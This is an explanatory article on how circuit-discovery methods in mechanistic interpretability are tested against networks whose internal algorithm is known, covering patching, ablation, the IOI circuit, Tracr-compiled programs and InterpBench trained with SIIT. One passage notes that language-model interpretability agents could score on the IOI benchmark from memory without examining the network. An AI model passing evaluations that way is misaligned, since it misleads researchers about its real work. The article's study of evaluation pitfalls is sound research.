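# Testing circuit-discovery methods on neural networks whose internal algorithm is known

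## What circuit discovery claims, and why it needs a known answer

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover, from a trained neural network's weights and internal activity, the algorithm that the network carries out. Much of this research concerns circuits. A circuit is the part of a network, usually a small part, that carries out one particular behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly. Given a network and a behaviour, a circuit-discovery method returns a list of components and connections. The list is a claim that these parts produce the behaviour and that one could switch off the rest of the network without losing it.

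In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the mechanism beforehand, so nobody can check whether the circuit a method finds is correct. Some researchers therefore test discovery methods on small networks whose algorithm they already know, either because they compiled the network from a program or because they imposed the algorithm during training.

### A transformer as a graph

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately.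 Each of these components computes its output from the residual stream and adds it back to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token that could come next.

Since components only ever add to the stream, the input of any component *v* is a plain sum of what came before it:

$$\text{in}_v = \text{embedding} + \sum_{u \text{ before } v} \text{out}_u$$

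Each term in the sum is a path by which the output of one component reaches the input of another. We can therefore draw the transformer as a graph, with components as nodes and these paths as edges, as Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) do in detail in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*. Because the stream carries every component's output forward, a head in the first layer has edges to heads in the ninth layer as well as the second. An attention head reads the stream in three ways, through its queries and keys (which determine where it attends) and its values (which determine what it copies), so an earlier component can have three edges into the same head. Ordinary transformers rescale the stream before each component reads it, and researchers usually count this step as part of that component.

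Even a small model can have a large graph. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each, which makes 156 components. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) reported about 32,000 edges in its graph. A circuit is a subgraph, often a tiny one. When the behaviour was picking a plausible end year for a war, their method kept 68 edges. Researchers also choose how detailed to make the graph. A node can be a whole head, a single neuron, or a head at one token position, so two circuits have to be converted to the same level of detail before they can be compared.

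### Changing one activation at a time

Discovery methods find circuits by interfering with the network and observing how its output changes. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" can illustrate these operations. The natural next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and gave a simple algorithm for it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

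This sentence is the clean input. A corrupted input differs from it only in what matters to the behaviour. Here we can replace the second "John" with "Paul", so no name repeats and therefore nothing favours Mary over John. A convenient measure of the behaviour is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is large on the clean input and should be near zero on the corrupted one.

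Suppose that some head H, in the middle of the network, detects that "John" has occurred before. Activation patching is the test of this idea. The researcher runs the network on both sentences and stores the activations, then runs it again on one sentence while overwriting H's output with the value stored from the other. If the logit difference moves, H carried information that the behaviour depends on. To patch an edge instead of a node, the researcher changes H's contribution to the input of one later component *v* only:

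$$\text{in}_v \leftarrow \text{in}_v - \text{out}_H^{\text{clean}} + \text{out}_H^{\text{corrupted}}$$

Every other component that reads from H still receives the clean value.

The swap can go in either direction. Noising puts the corrupted activation into the clean run, and if the preference for "Mary" collapses, the network needed H. Denoising puts the clean activation into the corrupted run, and if the preference for "Mary" appears, H's information was enough to produce it. The two tests can give different results. If a second head also detects the repetition and either head is enough, noising H alone changes nothing, while denoising H alone restores the answer. If the network needs both heads, noising either one breaks the behaviour, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

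This kind of patching shows that H matters, but not what H computes. An interchange intervention pairs the swap with a prediction from the hypothesised algorithm, which has an intermediate variable, "the repeated name". In the source sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the value of that variable is "Mary". If the algorithm runs on the original sentence with the variable set to "Mary", it outputs "John". The researcher then runs the network on the original sentence, but replaces H's activation with the one from the source sentence. If the network also outputs "John", and keeps matching the algorithm over many pairs of sentences, there is good evidence that H holds the repeated name. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "interchange intervention" more broadly, for the swap alone, with or without a prediction.

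### Ablation

Ablating a component removes its information, and there are three common ways to do it. Zero ablation sets H's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on H's average output as a constant, which zero ablation replaces with an arbitrary value. Mean ablation sets the output to its average over a reference set of inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names in the same grammatical template, which removes the information about which name H detected but keeps the information that a name was there. Resampling sets the output to its value on a single other input, as in the patching above. Conmy and colleagues preferred resampling, following Chan and colleagues' argument that zeros and averages both push the network into states it would never reach by itself.

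The choice of replacement activations affects the findings. One of the small transformers of Gupta and colleagues computes the share of opening tokens so far minus the share of closing ones. In that network, the median node outside the known circuit changed the output on 75% of inputs under zero ablation, but on none under mean ablation or resampling. Part of this contrast comes from training, which penalised the effects that resampling reveals, though Gupta and colleagues allow that the zero-ablation result may mean the known circuit is not entirely correct. Conmy and colleagues tested their method, ACDC, on two transformers compiled from programs. ACDC tries removing edges one by one and keeps those whose removal disturbs the output. It scored poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros, probably because most activations in compiled networks are already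 zero.

Ablation is also the usual way to check a finished circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how well the remainder reproduces the full network's behaviour, a property called faithfulness. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Miller and colleagues in which changing the type of ablation could reverse the ranking of discovery methods by faithfulness.

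### Why a faithful circuit can still be the wrong one

Faithfulness doesn't replace an answer key, because a circuit can do the job alone and still be only part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either one does. A method that finds only one of them scores perfectly on faithfulness but misses half the mechanism.

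Their own data contain a real case. The circuit they propose for IOI reaches a logit difference within 0.46 of the full network's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. A naive version that leaves out 13 of the circuit's 26 heads came within 0.1. By faithfulness alone, the naive circuit looks at least as good. The naive circuit and the full network behaved differently only when further groups of heads were removed from both, because the full network had spare heads that could compensate and the naive circuit did not.

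Conmy and colleagues found a different failure when, as a control, they applied three discovery methods to "reset" networks, which lack the trained behaviour. Under some settings, two of the methods could still find subgraphs that matched the network's output fairly well. The researchers took this as a sign that these methods are somewhat prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

So a method's output needs to be compared with a circuit already known to be correct. The same holds for any proposed checking procedure. Gupta and colleagues argue that such a procedure can be called valid only after it has distinguished true circuits from false ones in practice. This standard can't currently be met for ordinary trained transformers. Tan and colleagues, writing in 2026, know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for them.

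### The IOI circuit as an answer key

Early evaluations used circuits that people had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues took published circuits, labeled each edge of the network as inside or outside the circuit, and scored discovery methods by how well the methods reproduced those labels. The best known of these circuits is for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits, checking at each step which heads directly influenced the parts they had already identified. It has 26 heads in seven classes. Some detect the repeated name, and others pass this information to "name mover" heads near the end of the network, which then avoid the repeated name and copy the other one to the output. There is good evidence that this account is at least partly right. It implies that a second mention of Mary should confuse the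 network, and when the researchers added a sentence with one, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

However, an answer key must be right about everything it leaves out, which a good explanation need not be. The researchers acknowledged that they did not study the MLP blocks, although they found that removing the first one hurt performance on the task. Removing all the later ones together left the network unable to do the task, though it could still do it after losing any one of them. When the researchers knocked out every name mover head at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but a targeted search still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full network very differently, by as much as 87% of the original logit difference.

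Gupta and colleagues later resampled each node in turn on 10,000 IOI sentences and recorded how often the output was not the correct name. Nodes in the circuit had a mean effect of 0.028 and nodes outside it 0.009, so the labels do carry information. But the two groups overlap, and a quarter of the circuit's nodes scored 0.008 or less, which is the median for nodes outside it. These scores include sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong even without resampling, so a score that low may well reflect no effect at all.

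These small effects do not prove that the heads are irrelevant. If one head can stand in for another, removing either alone will change little, and Gupta and colleagues suggest such redundancy as an explanation. The omission of the first MLP is harder to justify. Its effect was 0.999, so resampling it spoiled the answer almost every time, yet neither Wang and colleagues nor the answer key that Conmy and colleagues used labels it as part of the circuit. It might be a proper part of the IOI mechanism, or it might prepare the tokens in a way that every behaviour of the network depends on. The key does not settle which, but scoring against it would penalise a method for including this MLP, the most influential node in the network, and not for leaving it out.

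Conmy and colleagues warned that their "ground-truth" was not fully reliable, that the published circuits probably include superfluous edges and miss more important ones, and that this limits what their scores can show. Their reference circuit for IOI has 1,041 edges, each a separate judgement. They also reported that ACDC, when optimising for logit difference, failed to recover the IOI heads that push against the correct answer, and that with another measure it found them only at very small thresholds. Later accounts tend to omit such caveats. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, describes ACDC as rediscovering "complete circuits" for IOI.

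The task is still popular. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly so that its findings can be compared with the published circuit, which is a reasonable motive for studying GPT-2 small but a poor one for grading a method. A newer problem is that some researchers now use language models as agents to do interpretability work, and because the circuit is so well known, such an agent could score well on IOI from memory, without examining the network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit, including the name movers, and lists what it calls the canonical heads from the literature, though it credits the work to Anthropic when most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

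### The steps of a ground-truth test

A test on a network with a known algorithm replaces the human reconstruction with a circuit fixed in advance. It has five steps.

1. Build the network and record which nodes and edges form its circuit. Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, is one way to do this. InterpBench, the collection that Gupta and colleagues released, offers 86 small transformers that they trained to follow given circuits.
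2. Run the discovery methods. The clean and corrupted inputs, the output measure and the type of ablation all need to be on record, since each can change the result.
3. Score what the methods return against the ground-truth circuit, counting both the false edges they include and the true ones they leave out. A true component or edge that a method leaves out is a false negative.
4. Diagnose the errors. A missing edge may have had no visible effect under the chosen corruption, another component may have covered for it, or the method may have estimated its effect badly. The answer key itself also deserves a second look, because training can leave some of the computation outside the intended circuit.
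5. Judge whether the result carries over to the networks people care about. The InterpBench transformers are very small and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on them will not give faithful circuits in the largest language models either, but a method that succeeds on them has still to show that it can cope with a network that does many things at once.

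## Compiling a program into transformer weights

The most direct way to get a network with a known circuit is to write the algorithm and calculate the weights from it, without training. This requires a programming language limited to steps a transformer can carry out, and a compiler that turns each step into an attention head or an MLP block. Most tests of this kind use the language RASP and the compiler Tracr.

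### RASP's operations

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Its variables are sequences with one value for each position of the input. A program derives every other sequence from two built-in ones: `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which numbers the input's positions from 0.

Like an MLP block, an elementwise operation computes a new value at each position using only the values already at that position. On the input "hello", for example, `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

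A program moves information between positions with `select` and `aggregate`. `select` compares two sequences, the keys and the queries, and returns a grid of true and false entries. Each row of the grid marks the positions that one position will read from. `aggregate` takes the grid and another sequence, and for each row averages the sequence's values at the marked positions. If a row marks the first two positions of the sequence 10, 20, 30, the result for that row is 15. Together, the two operations correspond to one attention head, and the grid is its attention pattern. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the marked positions in each row.

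RASP leaves out whatever a transformer can't do. It has no loops that run for longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A sorting program therefore can't keep swapping neighbours until the list is in order. Instead, it counts how many numbers are smaller than each number and uses that count as the number's new position.

### How Tracr builds the components

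Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the compiler in *Tracr* (2023). Tracr first represents the program as a graph of variables and works out which values each variable can take. It can work out these values because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance. It then gives each variable directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses at any layer. A categorical variable gets one direction per possible value, with a 1 in the direction for the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single direction, and the entry in that direction is the variable's value.

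Elementwise operations become MLP blocks. For categorical variables, the block is a lookup table, with an entry for every pair of values if the operation has two inputs. For numerical variables, the block's first layer identifies which narrow range the input falls in, and its second layer produces the output assigned to that range.

A `select` and the `aggregate` that uses it become one attention head. Tracr sets the head's query and key weights so that position *i* attends to position *j* with weight

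$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{100\,s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{100\,s_{ik}}}$$

where *s* is 1 if the program selects that position and 0 if it does not. The factor of 100 makes the pattern almost all-or-nothing, so if the program selects three positions, each gets a weight very close to 1/3. Every input must also start with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, for which *s* is normally 1/2. Its share is negligible when the program selects anything else, but when a row selects nothing, all the attention goes to the BOS token. Without it, the softmax would spread the attention evenly over the whole input.

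`selector_width` uses the BOS token differently. Its attention head always attends to BOS as well as to the *w* selected positions, but copies a value only from BOS, so its output is 1/(1 + *w*). An MLP block then computes *w* from this output.

Tracr doesn't accept all of RASP. In particular, it rejects selectors that combine two conditions with "and" or "or". If one added the attention scores for the two conditions, a position that met both would score 2 and a position that met only one would score 1. After multiplication by 100, the softmax would ignore the position that scored 1, even though "or" should select both positions. Programmers can work around this by creating variables that hold pairs of values, but Lindner and colleagues chose not to automate the workaround, partly because it adds MLP blocks and breaks the one-to-one match between selectors and heads. That match makes the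 compiled network easy to use as a reference for checking circuit-discovery methods.

### One program from source to circuit

The main example of Lindner and colleagues is `frac_prevs`, which computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the second line marks that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages `is_x` over the marked positions, which gives 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4.

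The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Five hold the position, six hold the token (a, b, c, x, BOS and a padding token), and one is always 1, for use as a constant. The embedding fills these twelve, and the remaining two, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, start at zero. Both are numerical because averaging a categorical variable over several positions has no natural meaning.

The program needs only one MLP block and one attention head, but the network has two of each. Every transformer layer consists of attention followed by an MLP block. The head that computes `frac_prevs` uses `is_x`, which the first MLP block produces, so the head must be in the second layer. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP block are therefore unused.

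| Component | Reads | Writes on "x a c x" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | nothing | nothing |
| MLP block, layer 1 | the token | `is_x`: 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention, layer 2 | positions (queries and keys), `is_x` (values) | `frac_prevs`: 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP block, layer 2 | nothing | nothing |

This layout matches Lindner and colleagues' plot of the residual stream for the same input, where entries change only after the first MLP block and the second attention layer. Their diagram of the compilation shows the same arrangement for a smaller vocabulary. Two of their labels could mislead a reader checking the layout. They describe the network as having four layers because they count attention and MLP blocks separately, and the diagram names the working head after `prevs`, although it also does the averaging.

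The true nodes are therefore the first MLP block and the second attention head. To find the true edges, one asks for each node which variables it reads and which component wrote them. If the whole embedding counts as one node, there are five:

- from the embedding to the first MLP block, carrying the token;
- from the embedding to the head's queries, carrying the position;
- from the embedding to the head's keys, also carrying the position;
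- from the first MLP block to the head's values, carrying `is_x`;
- from the head to the output, carrying `frac_prevs`.

With one head per attention layer, the full graph has 23 possible edges, so the other 18 are false.

Even in this tiny network, the answer key involves some judgement. The head's queries and keys also use the constant dimension and the BOS token, which don't appear in the program. Both come from the embedding too, so they add no edges here, but they would if token and position embeddings were separate nodes. The query and key edges carry identical values for any two inputs of the same length, so swapping in activations from another input of that length can't reveal these edges. Setting the values to zero does reveal them, because it destroys the attention pattern.

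A compiler also lets a researcher change a network's mechanism without changing its behaviour. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that detect an "a" followed directly by a "b". One program uses a single joint rule, and the other combines two separate tests. The two networks give the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible inputs of up to four letters.

### A collection of compiled programs

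A single network is a weak test of a circuit-discovery method, and RASP programs are slow to write by hand, so Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024, *TracrBench*) tried to get language models to write them. They chose 121 simple algorithms, many proposed by language models, and asked an early-2024 version of GPT-4 to write a RASP program for each. The full version of their prompt described the task with an example, explained RASP's operations, included parts of Tracr's source code and gave 20 solved examples.

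A program counted as correct only if it passed five checks:

1. It ran without errors.
2. It gave the same outputs as a hand-written Python function on 1,000 random inputs.
3. It passed Tracr's own validator, which catches some programs that Tracr would translate wrongly.
4. It compiled into weights.
5. The compiled transformer also gave the right outputs on the 1,000 inputs.

The last check matters because a correct program can still become an incorrect network. It is also easy to make small errors in the program itself. As printed in the Tracr paper, the sorting program counts the numbers "less than or equal to" each number. This count includes the number itself, so every number would land one place too far along. Thurnherr and Scheurer's version uses "less than".

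Of the 121 generated programs, 49 were correct, and the researchers wrote the other 72 themselves. They set aside 20 programs as prompt examples and tested several models on the remaining 101. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest pass rate, solving 57 tasks, mostly the easier ones, with up to five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the difficulty lay in RASP and not in the algorithms. The models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what current ones could do.

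TracrBench is less varied than its size suggests. About a third of the tasks, such as taking a square root or testing for a prime, treat each position separately. Such a program needs no attention, and its whole circuit can be a single MLP block, so a discovery method has almost nothing to find. Models were also prompted to avoid averaging over several positions, so heads like the one in `frac_prevs` are probably uncommon in the programs they wrote.

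### How compiled networks differ from trained ones

Gupta and colleagues point out that, unlike in trained networks, most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, and that it usually has only one or two attention heads, far fewer than GPT-2 small. They also plotted the weights of the first MLP block's output matrix for `frac_prevs`, and the compiled network's distribution looked nothing like that of a transformer trained on the same task.

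A second difference is the lack of superposition. Trained networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which requires features to share directions. Tracr reserves separate directions for every variable throughout the network, even when only one layer uses it, which makes the residual stream unusually wide. Each variable lines up with particular coordinates of the residual stream, so one can often follow the computation by printing the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Tracr also often produces more layers than the program needs because of how it assigns components to layers.

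Compiled networks also have no normalisation layers to rescale the residual stream. With normalisation, a stored value of 1/3 would reach the next component multiplied by a factor that depends on everything else in the stream at that position. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, reports that this factor varies more than 250-fold, and that Tracr relies on absolute position embeddings and bias terms in the MLP blocks, both of which many current models lack.

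Some of the differences come from RASP itself. A RASP program returns one definite value at each position, while a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Lindner and colleagues point out that real circuits often work by raising or lowering some of these probabilities, which RASP can't express.

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) tested how legible compiled weights are. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a transformer to translate the weights back into code. Their headline result, exact recovery of more than 30% of 1,000 test programs, comes from a test in which the decompiler was given the correct beginning of the program each time it predicted the next piece. When it had to continue from its own output, as it would in practice, it recovered 26% exactly,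 and 73% of its programs behaved the same as the original.

Neither figure directly measures how often the decompiler found the right mechanism. Exact matching is too strict, because different programs may compile to the same weights. Matching behaviour is too lenient, because about 60% of a sample of the random programs behaved the same as at least one other program in the dataset, though only about 5% were duplicates. The decompiler recovered a quarter of the programs word for word from the weights alone, but compiled weights are much easier to decompile than trained ones. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that trained weights are dense and unstructured by comparison, and that their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles.

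Others have since attempted the same for ordinary transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) has to prune the network and replace its normalisation with a linear approximation before it can look for a program. It also uses a new dialect of RASP with graded attention instead of true-or-false selection.

A method that succeeds on a Tracr network has therefore passed an easy test, and Lindner and colleagues call such evaluations "a minimum bar". Researchers disagree more about what failure means. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret Tracr's, so any failure would count decisively against the method. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, because a method might depend on properties that only trained networks have. Their caution seems right, because ACDC's results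 on compiled networks depended on the type of ablation. A failure can therefore come from a poor match between the ablation and the network rather than a flaw in the search.

### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by forcing the variables to share directions. They took a compiled network with a residual stream of *D* dimensions and added a single matrix *W* that squeezes the stream into *d* dimensions. Each component reads from the smaller stream through *W* and writes back to it through the same matrix. All the original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only *W*, to minimise

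$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *f* is the output of the original network, *hᵢ* is the output of its layer *i*, and hats mark the corresponding outputs of the compressed network. The first term penalizes differences in the final output, and the second penalizes differences in the layer outputs.

For `frac_prevs`, the residual stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with no loss of performance. At 8 dimensions, the most important variables (`is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the dimension for the token "x") mostly kept their own directions. The unused dimensions for "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, and the position dimensions overlapped. This resembles the superposition that researchers have seen in smaller toy models.

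Compression worked less well on the sorting program. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the gap to the variable that holds each number's target position. The original network had one direction for each possible position, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. The compiler's labels no longer described the compressed network exactly, even though training had rewarded agreement with the original at every layer.

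Compression also leaves unused components unchanged. In `frac_prevs`, the first attention layer and the second MLP block output zero for every input. Training can change only *W*, and any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero, so these components still contribute nothing after compression. Gupta and colleagues object to the approach because one could identify the unused components without a discovery method, by looking for those that always output zero. For InterpBench, they instead trained new transformers to follow the compiled circuits.

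### Later compilers

Several newer compilers can compile a wider range of programs. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) handles programs that contain loops. It gives every layer the same weights, so each layer performs one more pass of the loop.

ALTA also replaces Tracr's lookup tables with a list of rules, each specifying only the conditions relevant to it. For an MLP block to check whether a string of *N* symbols, each with *K* possible values, is in a list of *V* words, a full table needs *K* to the power *N* entries, while ALTA needs *V* rules. Shaw and colleagues used this to compile a program for SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but its MLP blocks need fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions. However, the longest examples can take up to 512 layers. *Bridging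 Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modifies ALTA to reduce the number of weights further, partly by storing two-valued variables in one dimension instead of two.

These changes make larger programs practical, but they do not make the networks much more like trained ones. ALTA still omits normalisation, and Shaw and colleagues say it shares many of Tracr's limitations. Their experiments also give a reason to doubt that training would find the algorithms people choose to compile. One task was to decide whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. A step-by-step program solves this at any length, but transformers trained in the ordinary way behaved more like a program that counts the ones and looks up the answer, and they failed when there were more ones than in the training data.

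In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained a pretrained language model to implement three RASP algorithms, and decoded the programs' variables from part of its residual stream. Unlike compilation, this method relies on training, so it does not guarantee that the model uses the intended algorithm.

Sah calculates the new weights directly, without training, and adds them to two pretrained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The construction stores a known reference value alongside each variable. Normalisation multiplies both by the same unknown factor, so their ratio stays correct. Sah reports 99.17% and 100% accuracy on 1,200 arithmetic problems with six-digit numbers. The new non-zero weights amount to less than 0.06% of each model. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who aimed to make arithmetic reliable, not to test circuit discovery. But in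 principle the same technique could place a known circuit inside a real language model. The surrounding network would be realistic, but the circuit would still occupy extra dimensions that Sah adds to the residual stream, and would be far easier to separate from its surroundings than a learned circuit.

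## Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

A compiled network has a known circuit but strange weights, while ordinary training gives natural weights but doesn't let researchers choose the algorithm. *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) illustrates this with the task of adding three numbers. A network could add two of the numbers first and then the third, or add all three in one step, and give the same answers either way. To know the circuit of a trained network, researchers have to train it to compute the answer in a particular way, as well as to get it right. Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench networks this way, using a stricter version of interchange intervention training (IIT).

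### Interchange intervention training

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) to build prior knowledge into a network. In one of the paper's tasks, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. On the paper's tasks, networks trained with IIT generalised better to new kinds of input than networks trained with the alternatives tested. They also matched the intended algorithm more closely, which is the only one of the two results that matters for testing circuit discovery.

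The researcher first writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and decides which part of the network should hold each one. This assignment is called an alignment. For the addition task, the algorithm might first compute *a* + *b* and then add *c*, and the researcher might assign *a* + *b* to one attention head in the first layer.

Each training step then uses two inputs, called the base and the source. Suppose the base is 2, 3, 4 and the source is 5, 1, 7. In the source, *a* + *b* is 6. If the algorithm runs on the base with *a* + *b* set to 6, it outputs 6 + 4 = 10. The researcher makes the same swap in the network, running it on the base but overwriting the chosen head's activation with the one from the source. The loss penalises the network if its output differs from 10. This is an interchange intervention used as a training signal:

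$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\Big(\text{Swap}(A, b, s, V),\ \text{Swap}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big)$$

Here *A* is the algorithm, *N* is the network, *V* is a variable of *A*, and Π(*V*) is the part of *N* aligned with *V*. Swap(*M*, *b*, *s*, *V*) is the output of *M* on base *b* when *V* has the value it takes on source *s*. The replacement activation comes from running the same network on *s*, so the gradient flows back through both the base and source runs, and both can contribute to updating the weights before the swap.

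A tiny network from Geiger and colleagues shows why correct answers are not enough. It computes logical AND, so it should output "true" only when both inputs are 1. It has two hidden units, and the researchers want each unit to hold one of the inputs. The initial weights are

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and the network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1 is above zero. This gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swap the first hidden unit. The algorithm has a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base, so it outputs "true". The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs "false". On a real (1, 1) input, each unit also picks up 0.05 from the input it should ignore, and without this leakage the total would not exceed zero.

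Swapping each of two variables across 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them. The share of swaps on which the outputs match, 81.25%, is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). A single IIT update raised the IIA to 100% and left the network's outputs without swaps unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss is zero for every pair of inputs, swapping the aligned variable always has the same effect in the algorithm and the network. They then call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. The effects can also match when the loss is above zero, as they did in the AND network after the update, because the loss depends on the network's raw output scores, while agreement depends only on the final answer. Larger networks have too many pairs of inputs to test them all, so researchers estimate IIA from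 a random sample.

### What IIT leaves unchecked

The guarantee covers only swaps of aligned components. IIT never swaps unaligned components, so its loss doesn't stop them from contributing to the network's computation.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3*x* + 2. It has three components, of which only one is aligned. The network can be right on every input and pass every aligned swap while the other two components still affect its output. For instance, suppose the aligned component P simply outputs *x*. Component Q reads P and doubles it, component R reads P and adds 2, and the network's output is the sum of Q and R:

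$$2x + (x + 2) = 3x + 2$$

With 1 as the base and 4 as the source, swapping P gives 8 + 6 = 14, which is what the algorithm outputs for 4, so the IIT loss is zero. But swapping Q alone gives 8 + 3 = 11, when the right answer for the base is 5. An answer key listing only P would leave out two components that do most of the arithmetic. A discovery method that correctly returned all three would have two of them counted as errors when scored against that key.

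### Strict interchange intervention training

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for the components that IIT ignores. It swaps an unaligned component *U* and penalises the network if the output moves away from *y_b*, the correct answer for the base:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\Big(y_b,\ \text{Swap}(N, b, s, U)\Big)$$

In the example above, this loss would penalise the 11. The network can reduce the penalty by moving the whole calculation into P.

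In the original version of SIIT, training repeats three steps with each batch of base and source inputs:

1. **Alignment.** Pick a variable of the algorithm at random. Swap it in the algorithm, swap its aligned component in the network, compare the two outputs and update the weights.
2. **Strictness.** Pick an unaligned component at random and swap it. Compare the output with the correct answer for the base and update the weights.
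3. **Behaviour.** Run the network on the base without any swap, compare the output with the correct answer and update the weights.

The third step uses a behaviour loss to keep the network accurate when nobody is intervening on it. Anders and Garriga-Alonso point out that this also works against the strictness loss in the second step. Both losses reward correct answers, but the behaviour loss lets the network use every component, while the strictness loss rewards it for not relying on the unaligned ones.

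In a test on four programs, Gupta and colleagues got the best average results when the strictness loss had half the weight of the other two losses. A lower weight gave unaligned components more influence on the output, and a higher weight made the aligned swaps agree less well with the algorithm. The best weight also varied between programs. For the 16 networks in their main evaluation, they used strictness weights from 0.4 to 10, with the other two weights fixed at 1. Only the network for `frac_prevs` needed a weight of 10.

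SIIT's strictness guarantees at most that unaligned components carry no information that varies across the task's inputs. An unaligned component can still contribute a constant to the answer. If R always outputs 2, swapping in its value from another input changes nothing and the loss is zero, but setting its output to zero would break the network.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso later replaced the three separate updates with a single update on the sum of the losses. They disliked that the original procedure kept switching between three objectives, though they confirmed that a single update did worse under the default settings. They suspected the optimiser, Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. When they shortened the span of these averages, a single update worked.

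Their second change guards against possible backup behaviour. If the strictness step swaps only one component at a time, the other unaligned components stay intact. Anders and Garriga-Alonso speculate that two unaligned heads could both copy the work of an aligned one, and that a later MLP block could compare the copies and ignore whichever one had been swapped. They did not show that this happens, but as a precaution they gave each unaligned component a 50% chance of being included in the swap, so that training disturbs many different combinations. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the networks they added later, but the 16 main networks come from the original procedure, which does not guard against this kind of backup.

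### How InterpBench was built

Gupta and colleagues report that 85 of the 86 networks in InterpBench are based on RASP programs. They had GPT-4 write 26 of the programs and took the other 59 from TracrBench, a collection by Thurnherr and Scheurer. The remaining network performs a simplified version of the IOI task.

The count is slightly off because a program that removes consecutive duplicate tokens appears in both the list of 16 main networks and the list of 69 later ones, leaving 84 distinct programs. Tan and colleagues also count 84, then add the released collection's two versions of the IOI network to reach 86.

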